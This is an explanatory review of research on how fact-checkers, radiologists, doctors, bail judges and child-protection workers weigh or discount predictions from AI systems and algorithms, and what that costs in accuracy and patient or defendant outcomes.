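Suppose that someone has to judge whether a statement is true. What they know supports odds of 2 to 1 that it is, and an AI puts the chance at 20%, which is odds of 4 to 1 against. If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, the correct conclusion comes from multiplying the odds: 2 × ¼ = ½, or a 33% chance that the statement is true. An overconfident person who treats their own evidence as worth 8 to 1 will arrive at 67%. So will a person who judges their own evidence correctly and ignores the AI. The table shows what happens when the AI's prediction changes:

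| The AI's estimate | Correct conclusion | Overconfident person | Person who ignores the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 6% | 11% | 33% | 67% |

The overconfident person still responds to the AI, but starts from too extreme a position. We can therefore tell the two apart by seeing how people's conclusions change across many different AI predictions.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true, with or without seeing probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. When the AI was confident, participants who saw its prediction were less accurate than they would have been if they had copied it. The researchers attributed at least 7.7% of wrong answers to errors in how participants updated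 their beliefs.

Participants under-used the AI's predictions almost entirely because they were overconfident. They reacted too strongly to their own information and about the right amount to the AI's. They were overconfident even though they put less effort into checking a statement when the AI was confident. The analysis assumes that all participants combined information in the same way, so some may have distrusted the AI.

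Agarwal and colleagues contrast this result with earlier research on radiologists, which attributed under-reliance to too little confidence in the AI. The cause may differ between professionals and online volunteers, or between reading scans and checking facts. If people are overconfident in their own judgment, showing them that the AI is accurate may not help much, because they may already know that and would instead need to learn how often they themselves are wrong.

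Experts have long been reluctant to believe that a formula could beat them. Logg and colleagues quote Daniel Kahneman's account of clinical psychologists meeting Meehl's ideas in the 1950s with "hostility and disbelief". Grove and Meehl found that training and experience made little difference to how well experts did against formulas. Experts should give their own judgement more weight than beginners would if expertise has made it more accurate, but many never see a record of their own errors beside the formula's.

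The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment discounted advice from both people and algorithms. They may have been overconfident, or they may have had useful information that the advice didn't reflect. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving experts only the information that the algorithm has. An expert who still overrides the algorithm, and becomes less accurate as a result, can't be relying on private information. If the same expert accepts equally accurate advice from a colleague, the expert is probably reacting to the algorithm label rather than being overconfident.

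## What is lost when doctors discount accurate AI?

A doctor who gives an accurate prediction too little weight will make more mistakes than necessary, but not every mistake harms a patient. A colleague may catch it, or the patient may recover anyway. Researchers have measured the loss of accuracy in some detail, mostly with old cases, where the doctors' decisions could not affect the patients. They know much less about how often patients have fared worse because a doctor discounted an AI.

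### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own judgement. (Two of the researchers also ran the fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o.) The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system. For each case, they saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

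The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic program trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition without using the clinical history, so radiologists who saw the history had information the AI lacked. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

Some of the radiologists read the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget what they had seen. The researchers could then compare the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI.

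Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to read every case and averaged their opinions. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with that average, which could be wrong.

By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and the researchers estimated that an ideal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's would reach 0.88. Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it shrank the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Offering some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results.

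Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also improved on cases they had been unsure about without the AI, and got worse on cases where they had been confident there was nothing to find. Overall, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI.

### The weight on the AI's evidence

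To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues described the radiologists' reasoning with an equation:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the odds the radiologist would give without the AI. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if the patient did not. An ideal reasoner would set both *b* and *d* to 1, which means multiplying their own odds by the strength of the AI's evidence. *Automation neglect* means giving the AI's information too little weight relative to one's own, so that *b* is smaller than *d*. *Automation bias* means that *b* is larger than *d*.

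In the best-fitting version of the model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a condition, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is 16 times as likely if the patient has the condition as if they don't. If the two assessments are independent, the correct odds are 16 × ¼, or 4 to 1, which is 80%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would reach only 38%.

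In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Before the experiment, the researchers had shown them how the AI's accuracy compared with that of radiologists, along with 50 examples of its predictions. Most of them therefore gave too little weight to an AI they did not consider inaccurate. Someone can believe a tool is good and still not know how much a particular prediction should change their judgment.

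Unlike the overconfident participants in the fact-checking experiment, the radiologists gave their own information about the right weight. Agarwal and colleagues do not try to determine whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misjudged how informative the AI was. They did rule out the explanation that radiologists were willing to raise a probability but not to lower it, perhaps for fear of being blamed for a missed disease, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

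### Why AI help can do damage

Automation neglect wastes good information, but it can't explain why some readings got worse. Suppose that the radiologist in the example recommends treatment whenever the probability is above 50%. At 38%, they would leave the patient untreated, as they would have done without the AI. If stronger evidence from the AI moved their estimate above 50%, the correct probability would be above 50% too. A radiologist whose only error is under-weighting the AI moves towards the correct probability but stops short of it. If the AI changes their decision, the new decision is the one that the evidence supports. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for people who give their own information full weight (*d* = 1), which is close to the weight they estimated.

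The radiologists' second mistake, which caused the damage, was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own assessment. The two overlapped because both were based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake *signal dependence neglect*, a broader form of correlation neglect.

Treating an AI's prediction as fresh evidence can even push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A shadow on the X-ray makes the radiologist 60% sure that this patient has it, and the AI puts the chance at 30%. Since 30% is three times the usual rate, a radiologist who treats the prediction this way will become more confident, moving from 60% to about 67% with the estimated weights. But the AI's prediction is already based partly on that shadow. If the AI usually gives a much higher figure for patients who have both the shadow and the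 condition, the radiologist should become less confident.

The radiologists' answers fit this pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than they did without it, while an ideal reasoner would have given lower ones.

In the next table, Agarwal and colleagues sort the readings by what would happen to a radiologist who treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence. The figures show how seeing the AI's prediction changed the average error, in percentage points. For example, if the specialists decided that a condition was present and the radiologist gave it a 70% probability, the error is 30 points. The last two columns are estimates from the model, and the bottom row averages the others, weighted by their share of readings.

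| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Actual radiologists | Simulated radiologists who only under-weight the AI | Ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 | −14.3 | −20.8 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 | −6.0 | −8.5 |
| All readings | 100% | +0.2 | −5.4 | −7.7 |

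An ideal reasoner with the same information would have removed roughly a third of the radiologists' average error of about 22 points. Simulated radiologists who gave the AI too little weight, but allowed for the overlap between its evidence and their own, still got most of that benefit. If the model is right, simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire, because they would also give more weight to evidence they had already counted.

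### Dividing the cases between radiologists and AI

Since showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not help on average, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether a hospital would do better to divide the work. In their scheme, the AI first reads every X-ray for free, while a radiologist's reading costs $10. Depending on the AI's prediction, the case then goes to the AI alone, to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or to a radiologist who does. The researchers inferred from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed condition.

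The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how much a missed condition costs. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%. Most of those radiologists should work without the AI's prediction. The AI should handle the cases where it is confident, because radiologists who saw its confident predictions improved but still did worse than the AI alone.

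The most accurate division of cases between radiologists and the AI would reduce errors and save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per case, compared with having radiologists read every case unaided. But this result depends on radiologists' mistakes in reasoning. If they reasoned ideally, they would do best when they could see the AI's prediction, and a hospital would send many more cases to a radiologist and the AI together.

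The calculation deals with one condition at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. It also assumes that radiologists would read X-rays as they did in the experiment, but a radiologist who knew that the AI had removed the easy cases might become more suspicious of the rest.

### Lung scans in working hospitals

Radiologists who use an AI every day for years may learn how much to rely on it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American health system that introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, somewhat more than half of them from after the tool was introduced. When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert.

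The radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the radiologists may have learned from seeing which flags were right, or may have begun to defer to the tool too readily. Radiologists also differed widely. Five years after the tool arrived, the median radiologist rejected almost none of its positive flags, while the most resistant 5% rejected about half or more.

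Patients' death rates after 30 days, 90 days and a year were roughly the same before and after the hospitals introduced the tool. One might conclude that the early rejections did no harm, but a rough calculation shows why the death rate can't settle this:

1. The tool flagged about 10.7 of every 100 scans. When the rejection rate fell from 30% to 12%, radiologists accepted about two more flags per 100 scans.
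2. More than 30% of people with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who get appropriate treatment. Treatment therefore saves about 20 in every 100.
3. Even if all of those extra flags were correct, accepting them would prevent about four deaths per 1,000 scans.
4. About 50 of every 1,000 patients died within 30 days anyway.

The true number must be well below four, since some of the rejected flags were false alarms, and a clot that a radiologist can dispute is probably smaller than average. Changes in the patients could easily hide an effect of that size. Emergency departments supplied 56% of the scans before the tool arrived and 75% afterwards, and the period included the Covid-19 pandemic. The comparison also counts the first year, when radiologists rejected the most flags, as part of the period after the tool arrived, so it does not compare times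 of high and low rejection.

Radiologists also diagnosed clots in about the same share of scans, 10.1% before and 10.3% after. If they had been missing many clots that the tool could find, we might expect a larger rise, though the change in patients makes this uncertain too.

Follow-up scans give more direct evidence about the rejected flags, but more than nine in ten patients with rejected flags had no second scan within 30 days. Among those who did, the radiologist and the tool both found a clot 31% of the time, and both found none 65% of the time. The published percentages and test statistics imply that this group had only 26 patients. Doctors presumably ordered the second scan because they were still worried, so these patients are not typical. Some of the clots may have formed after the first scan.

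A radiologist who rejects many of the tool's alerts may still have checked them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to look at the image behind it. Those who looked least often (at about 8% of alerts) and those who looked most often (about 45%) both rejected 19% of positive flags, while those in between (about 26%) rejected only 9%. The radiologists who looked least may have been passing over the alerts, while those who looked most were checking them and finding faults. The researchers plan to use the staggered introduction of the tool and the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate the tool's effects on patients' health.

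### An emergency department where doctors stopped using the AI

Doctors can also lose the benefit of an AI by not opening it. In 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study of SHAKED, a system built on several large language models. It suggests diagnoses and treatments for emergency patients at the Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel (Ynetnews, *A New Era of Emergency Medicine*, 2026). Researchers followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the system (Yesil, *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, 2026). Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% during the study.

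Each extra hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. Yesil concludes that doctors used it less because they were tired. That may well explain the drop late in a shift, but not a decline over four weeks, since doctors start each shift more rested than they ended the last. They may have found that they learned little from the software. They were more likely to open it when they needed a radiology consultation, which suggests that they chose to use it where it might help.

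Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but the difference could have been due to chance. The developers had told Ynetnews that the system cut the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. The comparison did not show reductions that large.

With 1,138 patients, the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. HFMA's *AI moves beyond revenue cycle* (2026) describes a study of 54,000 emergency visits in which a different tool, used to predict whether patients would need admission, cut the median stay by 12 minutes. If patients' stays typically vary by about three hours, the smaller study has a margin of error of roughly 20 minutes either way, so it would probably miss a 12-minute improvement.

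It is also unclear whether the doctors relied too little on SHAKED, because the ratings of its outputs don't show how often it was right when the doctor's own plan was wrong. Yesil reports that the researchers found no adverse events, so the study shows that the tool went unused but not that this harmed any patient.

### Doctors working with language models

Trials with written cases can show more precisely what doctors miss, because researchers can score the doctor, the AI, and the doctor with the AI on the same scale. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, alongside their usual reference materials (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The doctors with GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than those without it. GPT-4 alone did better than both groups, with a median score of 92%, compared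 with 74% for doctors using only their usual reference materials.

The doctors had to write their own questions to GPT-4, while the researchers wrote the prompts for the test in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A doctor who asked a narrow question may never have seen the answer GPT-4 gave in that test, so we can't conclude that the doctors saw the right answers and rejected them.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a remedy for this on the same written cases. They instructed GPT-4 to diagnose each case itself, compare its diagnosis with the doctor's, list the disagreements and comment on each possible diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 saw it after working through each case with their usual resources.

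| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with their usual resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI alone had a median score of 89.5% (the trial's summary gives 90%), and neither group of doctors who used it scored significantly lower. Once doctors had a full answer from the AI, they used most of what it contained, which suggests that much of the gap in Goh and colleagues' trial arose because doctors there didn't get such an answer. Doctors may also have become more used to AI between the two trials.

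Doctors in the group that answered first improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's opinion, and made them worse in 12. If they had always kept their first answers, they would have avoided those 12 changes for the worse but missed the 52 improvements.

The AI's second opinion was not fully independent of the doctor's. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where the AI answered first. Everett and colleagues think the AI was anchoring on the doctor's answer. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may therefore be counting the same evidence twice, the same mistake the radiologists made.

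Other trials and reviews have had mixed results. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a language model called Prof. Valmed saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined earlier studies and found that doctors with AI did not always do better than AI alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies that also covers other kinds of medical AI, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, and that junior clinicians benefit more than senior ones. It also found a larger benefit when clinicians saw the AI's output from the start. Everett and colleagues' trial pointed the same way, but the difference in its overall scores was small enough to be chance.

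GPT-4 is now far behind the best models. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* in which a later OpenAI model, o1, consistently outperformed doctors, including on real emergency department cases. MAI-DxO's lead over generalists was even larger than GPT-4's in Goh and colleagues' trial. Doctors who keep giving AI the same low weight lose more as it becomes more accurate.

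### Did patients come to harm?

Discounting a prediction harms a patient only if the prediction was right, the doctor chose a worse treatment because they discounted it, and the difference in treatment affected the patient's health. Experiments with old X-rays and written cases can establish only the first condition and part of the second.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study of heart attacks comes closer, because it linked doctors' decisions to their patients' later health. But those doctors never saw the algorithm's predictions, so the study is evidence of what patients lose when doctors misjudge risk without an algorithm. It doesn't show whether doctors would have used the predictions well.

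A trial in Kenya recorded how clinicians responded to an AI's advice and what happened to their patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI system. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The system used GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during each consultation, and showed a red alert when it classified something in them as wrong or potentially harmful to the patient.

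A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the AI's advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly: 918. Neutral: 40. Somewhat or clearly not: 42 |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully: 195. Partly: 573. Not at all: 232 |
| Was the clinician's decision to follow it or not justified? | Yes: 284. No: 716 |

In at least 439 of the 1,000 cases, the clinician did not fully follow acceptable advice and the panel saw no good reason for it. This minimum is what remains of the 716 unjustified decisions after subtracting all 195 cases of full compliance and all 82 decisions about advice that was neutral or worse, even though some of those may have been justified. This is strong evidence of under-reliance in real practice, although it depends on the experts' opinions and covers only the consultations in which the AI raised its most serious alert.

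Yet the trial did not detect a difference in patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The AI might have prevented as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one. Clinicians in the AI group kept better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

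This result leaves open whether ignoring the AI's advice harmed patients. Most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so much of the ignored advice may have been correct without making a difference within two weeks. Or the AI might have prevented more treatment failures if clinicians had followed it. The trial compared care with and without the AI. To measure the harm of ignoring advice, researchers would need to compare similar patients whose clinicians did and did not follow it. A simple comparison of those two groups would be misleading because clinicians choose when to follow the advice.

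*Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* reports a smaller experiment that raises similar difficulties. Doctors at one hospital saw an AI's reading of patients' heart traces on alternate days. About 17% of patients died in hospital, whether or not they came on an AI day. Patients admitted on AI days stayed an average of 13 days, compared with 17 for the others, but the two groups also differed in a blood marker of heart strain, so the AI may not have been the reason for the shorter stays.

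Serious harm is especially hard to measure because it is rare outside hospitals. Only 31 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis of the Kenyan trial died or were hospitalized, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in outcomes like these.

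## What happens when judges, caseworkers and managers override predictions?

Courts, child protection agencies and large companies often record both what an algorithm recommended and what a person then decided, so researchers can check whether overrides improved outcomes. The main difficulty is that a decision-maker may override a prediction for a reason other than the outcome it predicts, such as mercy. Counting those overrides as errors would overstate under-reliance.

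### Bail judges who could see the algorithm's advice

Kleinberg and colleagues simulated what an algorithm could do in place of bail judges who had never seen its predictions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) studies judges who received an algorithm's recommendations. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020.

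The algorithm added up points for facts such as a defendant's age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions, then converted them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining everyone with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 18% of all its recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

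Some of those overrides could reflect a judge's general strictness or leniency rather than skill at predicting. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and seven of them (10%) miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm recommends releasing 84, of whom 11 (13%) would do the same. The judge seems to have chosen better, but the rate may be lower only because the judge jailed more people. To check, we can limit the algorithm to releasing the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If six of them (9%) would miss court or be arrested, the algorithm was better at choosing whom to release.

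Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but uses a different cutoff for release will match it on this test, so any gap must come from ranking defendants differently.

The algorithm's 70 will include some people whom the judge jailed, so selective labels are a problem here too. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes from other judges' decisions, since the court assigned cases almost at random within each shift. They took all the defendants below a given score and, for each judge, plotted the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among those released against the share released. Then they extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone in the group. Many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the researchers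 did not have to extend the line far.

The researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, to about 16%. Following the algorithm could have prevented about 300 offences a year without jailing more people, a benefit they valued at $2.8 million.

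About 69% of the judges apparently did worse than they would have by picking people to release at random, though this figure is much less certain than the 90%. Even if the court had released everyone, the estimated misconduct rate among those released would have been 14.7%, lower than the judges' 15.9%. More people would still have missed court or been arrested, because the judges released only 83 of every 100 defendants. The number would have risen from about 13 to about 15 of every 100 defendants, while 17 more would have stayed out of jail. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would have freed about 1,950 more people a year and brought $58 million in earnings and government benefits.

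The 90% figure depends on assumptions about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Without any such assumptions, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the best or the worst about everyone beyond that, the share was still at least 87%. The result is fairly secure for this city but may not hold elsewhere, since Ben-Michael and colleagues' trial of a similar tool favoured the judges.

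### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those very likely to be worse than the algorithm and the rest. Misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm for the weaker group and 1.5 points lower for the stronger one. Judges who did well in the first half of the period also tended to do well in the second (the correlation was 0.64), so luck does not explain the difference.

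The stronger judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the weaker judges. Both groups gave similar weight to the facts that the algorithm used, and they had similar politics and years of experience. Police work was the only background that mattered, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

The difference seems to come from private information. Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as Dawes's judges had, but the stronger judges did better than theirs, so whatever they added to the recorded facts improved their decisions. Participants in Balakrishnan and colleagues' forecasting experiments mostly failed to make good use of private information, giving the algorithm about the same weight whatever they knew.

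The researchers could identify some of the reasons for the judges' errors, because judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. Weaker judges were less willing than stronger ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct.

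Weaker judges also became stricter after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while out on bail. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower. Stronger judges' release rates hardly changed. Across all the judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released stayed almost the same, so the extra caution achieved little.

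In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less on race. They also demanded money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision or conditions relating to drugs and alcohol. Sending someone to drug treatment may lower their risk, so part of the stronger judges' advantage could come from reducing risk as well as predicting it.

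### Were the judges pursuing something else?

The law in this city required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, though they may also have cared about mercy. Angelova and colleagues repeated the comparison counting only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crimes, and got similar results. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. At least 74% did worse within every group of defendants, whether divided by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. Racial fairness doesn't explain the result either. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm in release rates for equally risky defendants, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

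These checks would miss a judge's leniency toward groups such as single parents or the seriously ill. Such leniency could explain why judges release risky people, but not why they jailed 12% of the people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, or why they became harsher after hearing about a stranger's crime.

The objection is much stronger at sentencing, where risk is only one of several legitimate concerns. *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*, describes an influential theory called limiting retributivism, in which punishment may not exceed what the offender deserves and the risk of reoffending can matter only below that limit. Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing after it voted to abolish parole in 1994. Violent offenders were going to serve longer, and the state wanted to make room for them by keeping low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison.

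*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges paid some attention to risk scores. Nonviolent offenders whose scores were just low enough for a recommendation against prison or jail were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. The scores shifted punishment from low-scoring to high-scoring people without changing how many nonviolent offenders were locked up, and there was no solid evidence that reoffending fell. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

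Much of the explanation was age. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac compared what happened to young defendants with a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation:

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had followed every recommendation |
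|---|---|---|
| Chance of prison or jail | 4 percentage points higher | 15 percentage points higher |
| Length of sentence | 12% longer | 53% longer |

A judge who knows that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend but thinks a long sentence is undeserved has not relied too little on the prediction. A researcher who measured only reoffending would still count the leniency in this table as prediction errors. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' mistakes for this reason, and they expect judges to show the same reluctance to jail young people in bail decisions. This reluctance does not seem to explain Angelova and colleagues' results, however, because most judges in the city they studied did worse than the algorithm within each age group.

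Judges in Virginia used their discretion to spare some young people, but they also imprisoned other defendants whom the state had meant to divert. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that strictly following the scores would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. In the courts that responded most to the scores, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences widened, partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

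Better compliance by judges could have had only a limited effect. Even the best model Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. The model could still sort many defendants by risk, but the researchers could not tell how much of this information the judges already had.

### Who gets the blame?

A judge may also believe a prediction and still be afraid to act on it, because the public can blame the judge for a released defendant's crime but never learns which detentions were needless.

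Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, distinguished this fear from ignorance about risk. Kentucky judges could already see an algorithm's risk level (low, moderate or high) for each defendant. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they not set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The state did not change how the algorithm calculated risk, so judges learned nothing new from the recommendation about whether a defendant would misbehave.

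Under the new policy, decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of that increase came from judges who had been ignoring the risk levels, because the policy also required them to look at them. Albright estimated that judges had been using the levels in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. This suggests that judges weren't using the algorithm purely for information, since the recommendation should then have made no difference.

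A second check looked at people charged with minor offences who had no previous convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges can easily see without an algorithm that these people are low-risk, but the share of decisions without money bail in these cases still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that when a judge follows a recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, some of the criticism goes to whoever designed the recommendation. Judges might also have read the recommendation as a signal of what the state wanted from them, which would produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, the judges had been setting money bail for reasons other than misjudging the risk.

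Stevenson and Doleac found a similar pattern in the sentencing of sex offenders in Virginia. The state's rules provided for longer sentences when risk scores were high, but not for shorter ones when scores were low. Yet average sentences fell after the state introduced the scores. Several judges said in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than holding someone who would not have. A low score may have given judges a way to defend a lenient sentence if the person reoffended.

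Fear of blame, unlike mercy, is not a legitimate reason to override a prediction. A judge who jails a defendant predicted to be low-risk avoids a possible scandal, while the defendant loses their freedom and taxpayers pay for the jail. From the court's point of view, this is still under-reliance, but training judges to trust the algorithm's accuracy would do little to prevent it.

### Child protection staff who resisted wrong scores

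Overrides can also protect people from a faulty algorithm. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a tool that gave a risk score for each call to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff used the score, the caller's account and the family's records to decide whether to send an investigator. A software glitch made some of the scores wrong for a time, according to a later version of the paper by Fogliato and colleagues.

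The glitch was a useful test because the researchers could work out what score the tool should have shown. Staff changed their decisions once they had the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the score on the screen was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They couldn't see the correct score, so they must have noticed something else about the family that agreed with it.

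"Wrong" here means different from what the tool would have calculated with the correct data. The study therefore shows that the staff could catch some of the tool's errors, but not that they were right to override it when it was working properly.

### A score that helped without being followed

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate, and they chose to investigate in about 30% of cases. For about half of the households, selected at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, while the screen showed no score for the rest.

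The score predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The social workers knew this. They always had important information that the score did not use, and sometimes the law required them to investigate. For example, they had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history and the child's score was 1.

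Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records from across the state and counted visits of kinds that often accompany abuse or neglect. The ranges in the table come from the published standard errors:

| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | Without the score | Change with the score | 95% range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 166 | −34 | −71 to +3 |
| Urgent admissions | 543 | −69 | −153 to +15 |
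| Avoidable emergency visits | 137 | −16 | −49 to +17 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 79 | −34 | −69 to +1 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 | −12 to +2 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −2 | −9 to +5 |

Injury admissions fell by 21%. Each of these changes could be chance on its own, but all six went in the same direction. Combined into one index of harm, they showed a small improvement that chance would produce about one time in 20. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index. The share of children with extreme levels of harm fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison either. The trial is good evidence that the score helped, but only weak evidence of the size of the benefit.

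The score helped even though teams that had it did not investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring children more often, than teams without it. A researcher who measured reliance by how often social workers followed the algorithm would conclude that they had ignored it.

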